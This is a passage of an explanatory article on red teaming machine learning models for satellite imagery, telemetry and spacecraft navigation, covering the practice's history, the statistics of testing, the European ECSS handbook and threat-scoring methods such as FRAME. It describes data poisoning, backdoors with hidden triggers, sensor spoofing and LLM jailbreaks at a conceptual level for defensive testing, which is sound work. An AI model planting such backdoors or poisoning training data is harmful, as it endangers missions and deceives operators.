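# Red teaming machine learning models for remote sensing and space missions

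## What red teaming means and where machine learning is used in space

Red teaming means deliberately trying to make a system fail and reporting the failures to those responsible for it. Armed forces developed the practice, computer security specialists adopted it, and AI companies now routinely use it on language models. Some engineers also apply it to machine learning models that analyze satellite images, spectra (measurements of light split up by wavelength) and telemetry (measurements that a spacecraft sends to the ground about its own condition). These models learn statistical patterns from old data and apply them to new data. They are used to filter out cloudy images, look for forest fires, estimate what is in the soil and warn of faults on board.

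### From war games to machine learning

The term "red teaming" comes from the Cold War. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, 2025) describes simulations that the RAND Corporation, a research institute, ran for the US government, with a red team representing the Soviet Union and a blue team representing the United States. It traces the colours further back, to a Prussian tabletop war game of 1812 in which the enemy's pieces were red. *AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical challenge* (Gillespie, Shaw and colleagues, 2024) gives the simpler explanation that red meant the Soviets.

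One of the longest-running examples of red teaming began in the early 1970s, when the US Navy set up a team to look for weaknesses that the Soviet Union could exploit in American missile submarines. According to *The Role and Status of DoD Red Teaming Activities* (2003), by the Defense Science Board, which advises the US Secretary of Defense, the team worked from physical principles. It considered any threat that was technically feasible and operationally realistic, regardless of views about Soviet habits or politics.

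Majumdar and colleagues date red teaming's move into computing to the National Security Agency (NSA) in the 1980s, which looks about a decade late. *B2 Security Evaluation*, by Van Vleck, describes teams from the US intelligence community that tested a Defense Intelligence Agency computer system between July 1971 and August 1972 and eventually controlled it from a remote terminal. In 1974 the US Air Force published a similar study of Multics, then the most secure operating system on the market. In *Thirty Years Later*, Karger and Schell (2002) recall that they looked for flaws in Multics and also planted some. One hidden entrance, or trap door, opened only to a secret key, so that ordinary testing would not trigger it. They put another, in a harmless form, into a development machine at MIT, and the manufacturer, Honeywell, shipped that trap door to the Pentagon. Nobody found it until about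 a year after the study was published, although the study contained a hint.

By 1997 the exercises had grown to national scale. In one called Eligible Receiver, an NSA red team played North Korean, Iranian and Cuban forces, according to History News Network. *In Theory, Reality, U.S. Open to Cyber-Attack*, in the Los Angeles Times, reports that the team of about 30 specialists used shop-bought laptops and software from the Internet to gain access to the Pentagon's National Military Command Center in under three months. The US military formed a task force for computer network defence in response, according to the National Security Archive.

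*The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2018) proposed red team exercises for adversarial machine learning, the study of how to fool models that learn from data. Red teaming of machine learning models became much more common after the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, and almost all of this later work concerned language models.

### Two senses of the term

People have always used "red teaming" for two activities, often without saying which they mean. One is simulating an attacker. NIST, the US standards agency, takes this narrow view in its glossary, which defines a *red team* as a group with permission to emulate a potential adversary's attack on an organisation's security.

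The other is searching for any serious flaw, whether or not an attacker exists. The Defense Science Board counted devil's advocates as red teams, and gave the example of a committee that Donald Rumsfeld chaired in 1998, which used the same data as the intelligence agencies but reached different conclusions about the threat from ballistic missiles. Cancian (2017), reviewing Micah Zenko's book *Red Team* under the same title, warns that Zenko uses the term more broadly than most people with a military background, who expect a red team to take the adversary's point of view.

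Red teaming has no settled meaning in AI either. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) defines a red team as evaluators who search for vulnerabilities, limitations or potential for misuse, which includes limitations that appear without an attacker. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) complains that the term has become too broad to argue about, and limits its own detailed discussion to jailbreaks, which are prompts that get past a language model's safety restrictions.

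*From Firewalls to Frontiers* (2025) proposes treating AI red teaming as a specialised branch of cyber red teaming. One advantage is that testers would also examine the parts of a system that contain no AI. For a satellite, these would be the ground station, the radio link and the archive of training data. Majumdar and colleagues also want teams to look at the whole system, but they think security specialists have made red teaming too adversarial. They would have a team ask what the builders did, or failed to do, that could cause failure under real conditions.

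Satellite work seems to need the wide sense of red teaming. Few people would want to attack a model that estimates phosphorus in farmland, but it can still be badly wrong. Zaigrajew, Baniecki and colleagues (2024), in *Red Teaming Models for Hyperspectral Image Analysis Using Explainable AI*, audited a soil model of this sort without considering an attacker. A model that monitors a spacecraft's health is a more likely target, since an opponent might well want to stop it from detecting problems.

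The two activities also need different evidence. Simulating an attack starts from a threat model, which states who or what might cause a failure, and with what access, means and aim. A successful attack proves rather little if no real opponent could get the access the testers had. Someone searching for flaws has to show that the flaw would turn up in ordinary use and would matter when it did. Both count as red teaming here, and each case below is labelled *attack simulation* or *flaw search*.

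### How it differs from red teaming a language model

A red team for a language model tries to provoke bad responses, which Gillespie and colleagues say include hateful, pornographic, biased and plainly incorrect ones. *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies for Assurance and Security* (2026) reports that most red teaming of generative AI concentrates on jailbreak prompts and adversarial attacks, with little threat modelling. It also describes the usual automated set-up, in which one model attacks a second and a third judges whether the attack succeeded.

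Red teaming satellite models differs from red teaming language models in how the outputs are judged. Almost anyone can recognise vile text. Gillespie and colleagues mention that the AI company Anthropic enlisted several hundred untrained crowdworkers to make its chatbot misbehave and to assess its answers. They also describe the 2023 meeting of DEF CON, a hacker conference, where over 2,000 volunteers attacked large language models. The organisers made the task easy enough for children who couldn't program.

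A model that reads satellite data returns a class (cloud or no cloud), a number (a soil acidity of pH 6.3) or a forecast (the battery temperature an hour from now). To check the pH value, someone has to measure a soil sample from the field. An error counts as a failure only if it has a consequence. If the laboratory measures pH 6.2, the farmer would probably have done the same thing, but if it measures 5.2, the farmer may have left out lime that the field needed.

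Before starting, a tester therefore has to decide which physical truth to compare the model's output with and how large an error would change what somebody does. This is stricter than the advice for language models in *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (2024), which proposes that a team state its threat model, the specific vulnerability it is after and its criteria for success. For a soil model, the criterion could be an error of more than one pH unit on cropland. For a forecast of battery temperature, the people who fly the spacecraft would have to set the criterion, because only they know how many degrees of error would make them act too late.

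### Where the models are, and what an error costs

*Space-Domain AI Applications need Rigorous Security Risk Analysis*, a 2024 workshop paper by Weber and Franke from the company Telespazio Germany, sorts the uses of AI in space missions into six categories. The categories relevant here are satellite images and telemetry. The rest cover planning, reports, search and assistants that take requests in plain language. The uses below are ordered by how serious an error would be, from least to most. This order is a judgement, and it would change if an operator let one of the lower-stakes models trigger an action automatically.

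Soil estimation probably has the lowest stakes, because a bad estimate means the wrong amount of fertiliser and an ordinary laboratory test can detect the error. INTUITION-1, a small Polish satellite, carries a hyperspectral camera, which records many narrow wavelength bands for each pixel (192 on this satellite). Its onboard model was inspired by the winner of a public competition to estimate soil phosphorus, potassium, magnesium and acidity from such images.

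Machine learning is also used to screen images for cloud. Φ-sat-1, on the European Space Agency's FSSCat mission, filtered out cloud-covered images before the satellite sent its data down. If the filter misses a cloudy image, the satellite wastes transmission time sending it. Discarding a clear image is worse, because nobody on the ground ever receives it to check the decision. In both cases, the losses are still financial and scientific.

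The stakes of fire detection are harder to judge because they depend on what other monitoring exists. A missed forest fire can lead to deaths if nobody else is watching that forest, but the harm is much smaller if lookouts and aircraft are. False alarms send crews to the wrong place. Opponents can also cause errors deliberately. Weber and Franke cite an attack called Firefly, which manipulates automatic forest-fire detection by sensor spoofing (feeding a false signal to the sensor).

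Attacks on telemetry forecasting can endanger the spacecraft itself. A forecasting model learns how temperatures, voltages and currents normally change over time, and operators can treat a gap between forecast and reading as an early sign of trouble. Weber and Franke write that spoofed sensors could cause operators to miss a critical incident, or cause the system to trigger spacecraft controls when nothing is wrong. Either might end a mission, though people on the ground often have a chance to step in.

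Ground operators have much less chance to catch a model's error in vision-based navigation, which has no category of its own in Weber and Franke's scheme. A spacecraft that is landing or docking with another can estimate its position and orientation from camera images. A one-metre error at the wrong moment may cause a collision, and if the spacecraft is far from Earth, the collision will have happened before operators receive any sign of the error.

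Many remote sensing tasks are not safety-critical. A wrong answer wastes time or money or loses data, but nobody gets hurt. A flaw found in a soil map is therefore not a safety finding, even if the camera is in orbit. Some spacecraft functions, however, are critical to the survival of the vehicle and sometimes to people's safety.

### Why these models are awkward to test

Ground truth, the measurements a tester checks a model's output against, is scarce. For the soil competition, people collected 12 soil samples from each parcel of land and a laboratory analysed them, but this produced only one value of each soil property per image. A tester who notices an odd prediction in one corner of a field has no separate value for that corner to compare it with. Telemetry archives hold many readings, but very few come from a real breakdown.

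Computers on satellites are also less powerful than those on the ground. Zaigrajew and colleagues point out that this makes real-time processing difficult, and that engineers respond by pruning models, which means making them smaller while trying to keep their accuracy. Pruning changes the model, so the results of testing the full version on a workstation may not hold for the version that flies.

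Red teaming is most useful before launch because flaws are harder to fix afterward. Operators can send new software by radio, but many satellites are in contact with a ground station only for short periods, and the team has to check every update carefully because a faulty one may be impossible to undo. Some flaws will remain, and operators will have to work around them on the ground.

Engineers also can't reach the hardware, so if the images slowly change, they can't take out the camera to see whether the detector has aged. The same distance hampers attackers, who have to work through the scene below the camera, the radio link, or the computers and data on the ground. The Defense Science Board recommended red teams for activities that offer little opportunity to try things out, a description that fits spacecraft fairly well. The Board's example was the nuclear weapons stockpile.

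### Basic vocabulary

An *adversarial example* is an input that someone has deliberately altered to make a model get it wrong. An attacker might change the pixel values of a clear image just enough for a cloud filter to discard it, without a person noticing the change. An attacker without access to the image file has to change the scene or the signal instead, as in sensor spoofing.

In *data poisoning*, which happens earlier, the attacker tampers with the training data to change what the model learns. Somebody with access to a telemetry archive could relabel a failing battery's readings as normal, and a fault detector trained on that archive would then raise no alarm when a battery failed. Weber and Franke consider a compromised insider the most likely culprit for poisoned mission data, since outsiders would have more trouble reaching it.

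A *backdoor* is hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular pattern, called the trigger. Poisoning is one way to plant a backdoor. A telemetry model with a backdoor could forecast accurately for months and go wrong only after a certain short sequence of voltages. Researchers have already competed to find planted backdoors of this general kind. The Multics trap door, which had a secret key, is a clear precedent. Ordinary testing misses both because testers are very unlikely to hit on the key or trigger by chance.

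*Distribution shift* is a difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it is given in use. It can happen without an attacker. The images for the soil competition were taken from an aircraft on one day, 3 March 2021, while a satellite takes images of fields in other months and through the whole depth of the atmosphere. One version of the dataset matches the satellite's wavelength bands, which removes part of the difference but does not account for season or atmosphere.

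A tester with *white-box* access can see the model's internals, while one with *black-box* access has only its inputs and outputs. The Defense Science Board treated access as something the organiser of a red team can adjust. The Navy's submarine team saw the details of the programme it was criticising. A missile defence programme gave small groups of young engineers no classified information about the system they had to beat, but they still built countermeasures, and several worked well enough to go into flight tests. Any model used with satellites can also be tested with either kind of access. The winning soil model is public, so a tester can open it and follow a prediction through every step. A customer who can only submit images and receive soil values has to infer the model's weaknesses from those values.

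## What performance testing can and cannot show

Performance testing measures a model's average error on a held-out test set, which is data that its builders kept out of training. Engineers normally use it to decide whether a soil model or a cloud filter is good enough, and it works well for that. However, it is poor at revealing rare failures and failures in conditions that the test set doesn't contain, which are the main things a red team looks for.

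### What a held-out test measures

Builders usually split their data into three parts. The model learns from the training set, the builders compare candidate models on the validation set, and they run the chosen model on the test set to estimate how it will do on new data. ECSS's *Machine learning handbook* (2024) gives splits of 80-10-10 or 70-20-10 per cent as common for collections of under 10,000 samples, and 98-1-1 for those above a million. (ECSS is the body through which European space agencies and companies write their engineering standards.)

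ECSS advises builders to use the test set only once. If they look at the test score, change the model and test again, they gradually fit the model to the test set, and the score overstates its performance.

A held-out test can measure a model's average error very precisely. The soil competition kept 1,154 images for testing. If a model's errors in soil acidity have a standard deviation of 0.3 pH units across those images, the standard error of the average is 0.3/√1,154, or about 0.009. The tester then knows the average error to within roughly 0.02 pH units, which is precise enough for most farmers.

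That calculation assumes that the test cases are independent draws from the conditions in which people will use the model. Success on one case must not make success on another more likely, and snow, for instance, must be as common in the test images as it will be below the satellite. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, made the second point about ordinary software. They wrote that the same operating system can be much more reliable at one site than at another, and that they knew of no method for converting test results from one environment into a prediction for another.

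### How satellite data break the assumption

Satellite images are rarely independent. Two neighbouring patches of farmland share the same soil type, weather and haze, and often the same farmer, so a model that gets one right will probably get the other right too. If a random split puts one patch in the training set and the other in the test set, the test partly measures how well the model has memorised that area. ECSS warns of *data leakage*, in which information from the test set enters training, and mentions time series and hierarchical data as cases to check, but it doesn't discuss the distance between samples on the ground.

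Telemetry has the same problem across time. A battery's temperature barely changes from one second to the next, so a random split puts nearly identical readings in both the training and test sets. ECSS recommends keeping the data in time order so that a forecasting model doesn't learn from readings taken after the period it has to predict.

The test data may also cover only a narrow range of the conditions in which the model will be used. The soil competition's images all came from a single day's flight, so they can show how a model's performance varies between fields but not between days. Test data from a single region or sensor has the same limitation. A model may have come to rely on the pale soil of one district or a quirk of one detector, and test images from the same district and detector won't reveal this.

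Builders can hold out whole districts, days or orbits for testing instead of random patches. The score often gets worse, but it better predicts how the model will do somewhere new. It is also less precise, because ten held-out districts are closer to ten independent cases than to the thousands of images they contain.

### The rule of three

Average error is a poor guide to how often a model fails badly. To measure that, a tester has to define a failure, such as an error of more than one pH unit on cropland, and count how many occur. The model's true failure rate may be above zero even if no failures occur in testing.

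Let *p* be the probability of failure on each case. Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, give the standard formula for the chance of at least one failure in *n* independent cases, 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The chance of no failures is therefore (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the failure rate at which a clean run would have only a 5% chance of happening:

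(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is very close to −*p*, so

*p* ≈ 3/*n*

By the rule of three, if a model has no failures in n test cases, the 95% upper confidence bound on its failure rate is about 3/n. For 1,154 cases, the bound is 0.26%, or about one in 385, so the test can't distinguish a model that fails once in a thousand images from one that never fails. A single failure would raise the bound to about 0.41%.

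To bound a model's failure rate at one in a million, a tester needs about 3 million cases without a failure. At the soil competition's rate of 12 samples per parcel, testing on 3 million parcels would require 36 million soil samples.

Dependence between images raises the bound. Suppose the 1,154 images come in groups of ten neighbours, and the model always gets a whole group right or a whole group wrong. There are then only about 115 independent cases, and the bound rises tenfold to 2.6%. Real neighbours don't agree so perfectly, so the correct bound lies between 0.26% and 2.6%, and finding it would take a study of how the errors cluster. For the single flight day, *n* is 1. The approximation fails there, but the exact formula gives an upper bound of 95%, so the test shows almost nothing about other days.

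If a failure condition occurs once in 100,000 scenes, as sunlight glinting off a greenhouse at a certain angle might, the chance that 1,154 random scenes include it is 1 − (1 − 0.00001)¹¹⁵⁴, or about 1.15%. A satellite that takes 1,000 scenes a day would capture it about every 100 days. Even if the test set included it, a tester might overlook it, because an error of 3 pH units on one scene adds less than 0.003 to the average error over 1,154.

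### Very high reliability

Some systems need failure rates far below one in a million. The best-known requirement comes from civil aviation, which allows fewer than 10⁻⁹ catastrophic failures per hour of flight. Littlewood and Strigini thought this quite reasonable. At that limit, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft flying for 30 years would still have a probability of about 0.1 of at least one such failure.

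Butler and Finelli, who worked at NASA, calculated how long it would take to test whether a system has only a 10⁻⁹ chance of failing during a 10-hour mission. Such a system runs for an average of 10¹⁰ hours before it fails, so one copy would have to run for about 1.14 million years to produce the single failure that the simplest estimate needs. Ten thousand copies running side by side would still take 114 years.

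They also considered whether engineers could fix bugs as they found them and extrapolate the improvement. Using six programs from an earlier experiment, they estimated that finding the last bug that mattered would take between 45,000 and 680,000 years, depending on the program.

Littlewood and Strigini started instead from what an observer should believe after a period without failures. They assumed a constant failure rate, about which the observer knows nothing beforehand. After *t*₀ hours without a failure, the probability of getting through another *t* hours is

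*t*₀ / (*t*₀ + *t*)

With no other evidence, a system that has run for 1,000 hours without failure has a 50% chance of surviving the next 1,000 and a 9% chance of surviving the next 10,000. To have a 50% chance of surviving another 10⁹ hours, it must already have run for 10⁹. An observer with other good reasons for confidence can justify better odds, but most of the confidence then comes from those reasons rather than the test. Littlewood and Strigini considered the likely reasons, including a good development process, redundant versions of the software and formal proof, and concluded that even together they would not justify confidence in 10⁹ hours of operation.

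IEC 61508, an international standard for safety-related electronic systems, seems to accept part of this argument. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the standard highly recommends probabilistic testing at its most demanding safety level, but says that demonstrating ultra-high reliability that way is very difficult.

Butler and Finelli found an exception that may matter for satellites. A system that receives few inputs is much easier to test if each test is quick. At a tenth of a second per test, testing to their aviation-grade target would take 1.32 years for a system with one input a day, and 16 days for a system with one input a month. An image model could qualify, since a computer on the ground can run it through years of images in a short time. But Butler and Finelli also pointed out that testers have to check whether each answer is right, which often takes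 longer than running the program. Checking a model's answers about soil requires laboratory analysis.

Simulation can make much longer tests practical. Software that draws a picture of a spacecraft for a docking camera already has the exact position, so nobody has to measure the correct answer. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, agreed that fast, cheap computers had made very long simulated tests feasible. However, the test equipment may be flawed, and so may the *oracle*, which is whatever decides if an answer is correct. ECSS says that good simulators differ little from reality but that the difference is hard to quantify. Three million rendered images without a failure give a bound of one in a million on the failure rate for rendered images, but that bound may not hold for real ones.

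Testing can still support modest claims. In 2011 Littlewood and Strigini complained that people had read a fixed limit into their earlier paper, often a failure probability of 10⁻⁴ or 10⁻⁵ per demand. They had meant that the limit depends on the system, the evidence and the money available. If an operator wants a cloud filter to discard fewer than 1% of clear images, and the filter keeps all 300 in a test on independent clear images, that is enough to establish the claim.

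### What a red team's results mean

A red team picks cases because it expects the model to fail on them. A single failure shows that the model can fail, however good its average performance is, but not how often it will fail in use. If testers choose 50 smoky scenes and a cloud filter gets 40 of them wrong, that doesn't mean it will fail 80% of the time in use.

When a red team finds a condition that makes the model fail, performance testers have to measure how common the condition is and how often the model fails under it to work out the overall rate of these failures. If thin smoke appears in 2% of scenes, and the filter fails on 30% of a random sample of smoky scenes, then smoke causes failures in about 0.6% of all scenes. ECSS describes a suitable method called *slicing*, in which testers measure performance separately on a subset of interest, collecting more data for it if necessary.

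This arithmetic doesn't apply to a deliberate attack, because an attacker can choose when to create the condition. A pattern that occurs naturally in one scene out of 100,000 may appear in exactly the scene that matters.

Littlewood and Strigini cite data on some large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused errors only about once in 5,000 years of running. Removing such a fault barely lowers the failure rate, so a red team should probably spend time on it only if the failure would be disastrous or an opponent could trigger it deliberately.

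A search that finds nothing is harder to interpret than one that finds a flaw, because what it shows depends on the search's *power*, the probability that it would have found a serious flaw if there was one. Suppose the engineers think beforehand that there is a 50% chance of a serious flaw. If a search with 80% power finds nothing, the chance falls to (0.5 × 0.2) / (0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5), or 17%. If the search has only 10% power, the chance falls only to 47%.

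The most direct way to measure a red team's power to find flaws is to plant some and count how many it finds. The trap door planted in Multics was an accidental experiment of this sort, and it reached the Pentagon undetected. Planted flaws are especially useful for studying backdoors, which tests on clean data miss. But the measured power applies only to flaws that resemble the planted ones, so a team that finds nine out of ten planted backdoors may still be bad at noticing that a model fails in winter.

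### Red teaming compared with other tests

People sometimes confuse red teaming with three other kinds of test. One is the *robustness benchmark*, a fixed collection of degraded inputs, such as images with set amounts of noise or blur, that anyone can use to compare models.

*Formal verification* proves mathematically that a property holds for every input in a defined region. It could prove, for example, that no change of less than 1% in the pixel values will make a cloud filter discard a particular clear image. This is a much stronger result than any number of successful tests, but ECSS says that verification becomes difficult even for shallow neural networks and can need more computing power than training did. Littlewood and Strigini add that a proof applies to a formal description of a product and its surroundings, which may differ from the real ones.

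In *independent verification and validation*, a separate organisation checks that a system meets its specification (verification) and serves its intended use (validation). Critical Software, which sells this service to space missions, adapts a European Space Agency (ESA) guide to each mission.

| Kind of test | Question | Choice of cases | Output | When it stops |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Performance testing | How large is the average error? | Held-out data, ideally a random sample of the conditions of use | An average with a margin of error | At the end of the test set |
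| Robustness benchmark | How much worse does the model get as its inputs degrade? | A fixed list of degradations | A score for each degradation | At the end of the list |
| Formal verification | Can the output ever break a stated rule? | Every input in a defined region | A proof, a counterexample or no answer | When the method gives an answer or the computing budget runs out |
| Independent verification and validation | Does the system meet its specification and serve its intended use? | Cases based on the requirements and the mission | A record of requirements met and problems found | When the reviewers have covered the agreed requirements |
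| Red teaming | How can this system fail? | Cases that the testers expect to fail, revised as they learn | Reproducible failures and their conditions | When time or money runs out, or new findings become rare |

It is harder to know when to stop red teaming than other kinds of testing, because there is always something else to try. If a red team finds nothing, its report therefore needs to include what the team tried and for how long.

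### The European handbook

ECSS published its machine learning handbook, ECSS-E-HB-40-02A, on 15 November 2024. ESA's *Machine Learning Qualification Handbook*, a set of pre-publication slides, names Airbus as the convenor of the working group. The other members came from ESA, the French and German space agencies, and the companies MathWorks, Spacebel and ArianeGroup. The public review produced 180 comments. The published handbook's title no longer includes the word "Qualification".

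The handbook gives advice, not requirements. It excludes the most critical category of software, on which lives may depend. ECSS explains that its existing software quality rules suit deterministic control algorithms and not systems that learn.

ECSS says a team should assess its data before choosing a model. The team should know where the data came from, check it for missing values, duplicates and bias, and compare it with the *operational design domain*, a description of the conditions in which the system is supposed to work. For a camera, this description might include the range of brightness it will encounter. The data should also cover worst cases and corner cases. ECSS warns against putting artificially altered copies of images in the test set, though they are useful for training.

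ECSS guidance on model testing covers much more than average error. Testers can add noise, feed the model data unlike anything in its training set, or flip bits in its memory to imitate radiation damage. If engineers shrink the model for the satellite's computer, ECSS recommends repeating the evaluation on the smaller version and again on the target hardware.

Its section on statistical testing includes *subset simulation*, which combines some advantages of red teaming and performance testing. The method moves towards failure in stages and estimates the probability of reaching each stage from the one before. If that probability is 10% at each of six stages, the overall probability of failure is one in a million, and the tester may need only thousands of simulated cases to estimate it. Unlike a red team's search, this gives a failure rate, but it requires a simulator and a believable model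 of how often each input occurs, so the doubts about simulated tests apply here too.

ECSS mentions adversarial testing only briefly. It classifies attacks by how much the attacker knows and by whether they poison the training data, alter the input or extract the model. The handbook leaves the details of attacks and defences out of its scope, and says only that projects can consider adversarial testing case by case, depending on how feasible each attack is. It doesn't mention red teaming. But ECSS acknowledges that a model may have unintended behaviour that requirements-based tests don't reveal, which is a good argument for having a red team.

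For the whole system, ECSS recommends a *failure modes and effects analysis*, in which engineers list the ways each component could fail and trace the consequences. ECSS gives the example of a model that estimates a lunar lander's height. The lander wastes fuel if the model makes the engines fire too early and crashes if they fire too late.

ECSS would then surround the model with a *safety cage* of simpler components that block or replace dangerous outputs. In a rendezvous between two spacecraft, an image model might estimate the distance while a Kalman filter, a standard method of tracking a moving object, calculates the range in which the answer should lie. An answer outside that range raises an alarm. ECSS prefers conventional software for the cage and advises, "Do not mitigate ML with more ML." The cage makes the model's rare failures less dangerous, so the model doesn't have to be as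 reliable. But a wrong distance within the expected range would still get through, and a red team might well start by trying to produce such errors.

ECSS also recommends monitoring the model after launch, because sensors wear out and the inputs become less like the test data. A team that uploads a new version can first run it alongside the old one without letting the new version control anything.

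ESA has since funded a project on verification and validation of machine learning, which it hopes will help extend the handbook and lead to an industry-wide standard. The companies KP Labs and Airbus Defence and Space are working on it with ESA's technology centre in the Netherlands. They plan to write recommendations, build a software framework for testing, and try the process on telemetry anomaly detection, vision-based navigation and Earth observation.

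The three trials would be the main addition, since the handbook's own examples are short sketches. So far ESA has posted only placeholders for the project's code and publications, but it links to two tools. One formally verifies neural networks. The other is for *conformal prediction*, which gives a range of answers instead of a single one, wide enough to contain the truth in, for example, 95% of cases. In its usual form, that guarantee holds only if the data used to set the width are like the data in use, so a soil model calibrated on one day in March could give ranges that are too narrow in July.

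## Threat analyses that decide what to test

A red team can't test everything, so it needs a way to choose. In a threat analysis, people work out on paper how a system could go wrong and who might cause it. This costs little and requires no access to the model, but the results are educated guesses that the red team then has to test.

### From a mission to a list of targets

Analysts start by listing what a mission uses machine learning for. For each use, they trace the data from the sensor to the decision, including the data used to train the model. They then ask who or what could interfere at each point, and rank the possibilities by feasibility and potential harm.

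Weber and Franke followed these steps in 2024, except for the ranking. They divided a model's life into development, training and operation, and considered eight sources of threat. Six are people acting deliberately: professional hackers, state-sponsored actors, organised criminals, terrorists, competitors and compromised insiders (employees who help an outside attacker for money). The other two are human error and environmental factors, such as a failing sensor. They added these two to a list they had adapted from EBIOS, a French risk-management method.

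The resulting table lists 16 risks, of which 12 apply to telemetry models and 11 to image models. Some, such as an employee storing training data in a format that the software can't read, involve no attack. Compromised insiders are a likely source of all 11 image risks, so a red team for an image model should probably give some of its testers the same access as an ordinary employee.

The table has at least one gap. Weber and Franke apply sensor spoofing only to telemetry, although the Firefly attack worked by sending forged image data to a ground station. A red team that copied the table for a fire-detection model would leave out an attack that researchers have already demonstrated.

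ESA has funded a more general catalogue of AI security risks, but only registered users from ESA member states can see it in full. The public summary, PINEBERRY's *Graphical Introduction to AI Security Risks for Space Applications* (2025), describes nine common risks and ways to reduce them. It also maps them to standards from NIST, the software security group OWASP and the data company Snowflake. The summary is educational material for several industries, including medicine and finance, so a team still has to decide which risks matter for its own mission.

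One risk in the catalogue is data leakage, which KP Labs' *PINEBERRY* (2025) covers under *Detect Leaking Data*. Here the term means confidential information getting out, whereas ECSS uses it for test data getting into the training data. *PINEBERRY* also mentions overreliance, or trusting a model too much, which has no equivalent in Weber and Franke's table. A red team could test for it by planting an error in a forecast and seeing whether the operators notice.

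### How FRAME calculates a score

Shapira, Shigol and Shabtai (2025), in *FRAME*, tried to automate the ranking. Someone who knows the system fills in a questionnaire about it with one attacker in mind, such as a customer or an employee. For each type of attack, FRAME then combines three estimates:

- *Feasibility* is how well the attacker can meet the conditions for the attack, such as being able to alter the training data. The answers give each condition a score from 0 to 1, and FRAME multiplies these together. It then takes logarithms and rescales them so that the most feasible attack on the system gets 1 and the least feasible gets 0.
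- *Success rate* comes from published experiments on similar models. If there is no exact match, FRAME uses a weighted average of looser matches.
- *Impact* depends on how much damage the attack would do, according to the person filling in the questionnaire.

Feasibility times success rate gives the likelihood of an attack. FRAME works this out separately for digital attacks, such as altering an image file, and physical ones, such as altering the scene. It then combines them:

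likelihood = 1 − (1 − digital likelihood) × (1 − physical likelihood)

score = 10 × likelihood × impact

Suppose the digital version of an attack has a feasibility of 0.8 and a success rate of 90%, and the physical version has a feasibility of 0.3 and a success rate of 50%. The likelihoods are 0.72 and 0.15, which combine to 0.76. With an impact of 0.9, the attack scores about 6.9 out of 10.

The impact formula is probably missing a "1 −" at the front, so anyone reproducing the method should check it. As printed, it multiplies together (1 − severity) for each kind of harm, so the result falls as the harm gets worse, but the text says it should rise.

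### Scores for five satellite systems

In February 2026 Shigol, Peled and colleagues, in *Risk Assessment for ML-Based Applications in Satellite Systems*, adapted FRAME to space. They added research on attacks against satellites to its records, and introduced weights for how exposed a model is:

| Factor | Weights |
|---|---|
| Where the model runs | User equipment 1.0, ground 0.7, payload 0.4, bus (the spacecraft's own power, control and communications) 0.1 |
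| Orbit | Low 1.0, medium 0.8, geostationary 0.7 |
| Operator | Private or research 0.8, commercial 0.5, government 0.2 |

Shigol and colleagues describe the weights as heuristic, not measured probabilities. They applied the method to five systems from published studies. For each system, they averaged the scores of the top five attacks and grouped the averages by whether an attack makes the output wrong (integrity), makes the system slow or unavailable (availability) or extracts information (privacy). The table gives each system's lowest and highest averages.

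| System | Average scores |
|---|---|
| Beamforming, which steers a satellite's radio beams | 8.64 to 9.03 |
| Frequency allocation between beams | 8.93 |
| Detection of unusual radio traffic | 8.34 to 8.41 |
| Fault detection from telemetry | 6.26 to 7.23 |
| Anti-jamming control, which changes channels to avoid interference | 6.45 to 6.97 |

Anti-jamming control and telemetry fault detection have lower scores than the other three systems, although the paper's abstract singles them out as "especially vulnerable". The abstract also says that membership inference, or finding out whether a particular record was in the training data, poses less risk in practice. That may be true, but the paper gives no score for it, and some other privacy attacks scored highly. Data reconstruction against the beamforming model scored 8.73, slightly more than the 8.64 for availability attacks.

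The beamforming model runs on board a geostationary satellite, so its weights are probably 0.4 and 0.7. If these weights simply multiplied the likelihood of each attack, no score could reach 5, but the model's integrity attacks averaged 9.03. This is probably because FRAME's rescaling gives the most feasible attack on each system a 1, however hard that attack is to carry out. A score of 9 therefore doesn't mean that an attack is likely, and scores can't safely be compared between systems, so the table doesn't show whether beamforming is more vulnerable than anti-jamming control.

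The ranking of attacks within a system is more useful. Targeted poisoning by an attacker who sees only the model's decisions ranked in the top five for four of the five systems, with an average score of 8.42. The equivalent evasion attack, which alters the model's input, ranked in the top five for two systems and averaged 7.99.

Shigol and colleagues checked whether their weights affected the results. For example, they changed the geostationary weight to 0.4 and to 0.9, and integrity attacks still ranked highest. This is a weak test, because all attacks on a given satellite involve the same orbit, so changing that weight can hardly change their order. Varying the success rates or the impact scores would have tested the ranking better.

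### Where the analyses agree and differ

The analyses broadly agree that integrity attacks matter most. Nine of Weber and Franke's 16 risks concern integrity, and Shigol and colleagues conclude that such attacks pose the greatest risk to satellites. Shapira and colleagues reached the same conclusion for the six systems they first tried FRAME on. This makes sense for most satellite models, since operators usually notice when a model stops working but may act on a wrong answer.

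However, the agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. Shigol and colleagues used FRAME and cited Weber and Franke, so the analyses are not independent. Over 80% of the attack records in FRAME concern integrity, and about 4% concern availability. Researchers may have studied integrity attacks more because they are more dangerous, or because they are easier to demonstrate on a computer.

The analyses differ over who is likely to cause trouble. Weber and Franke include accidents and attribute most risks to insiders. Shigol and colleagues list six kinds of attacker, from activists to states, and associate poisoning with competitors who want to make a rival's system worse. They mention damage from cosmic radiation, but their scores cover only deliberate attacks. A team that also wants to find ordinary flaws needs Weber and Franke's wider list.

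### Gaps in the attack catalogues

Analysts can take many possible attacks from existing catalogues. The best known for spacecraft is The Aerospace Corporation's *Space Attack Research & Tactic Analysis (SPARTA)*, which dates from 2022. According to the *SPARTA User Guide*, it includes both theoretical attacks and ones demonstrated in laboratories, hacking workshops or orbit. Nearly every technique has provisional risk scores from 1 to 25, one each for missions of high, medium and low criticality. Users are supposed to adjust these scores for their own system.

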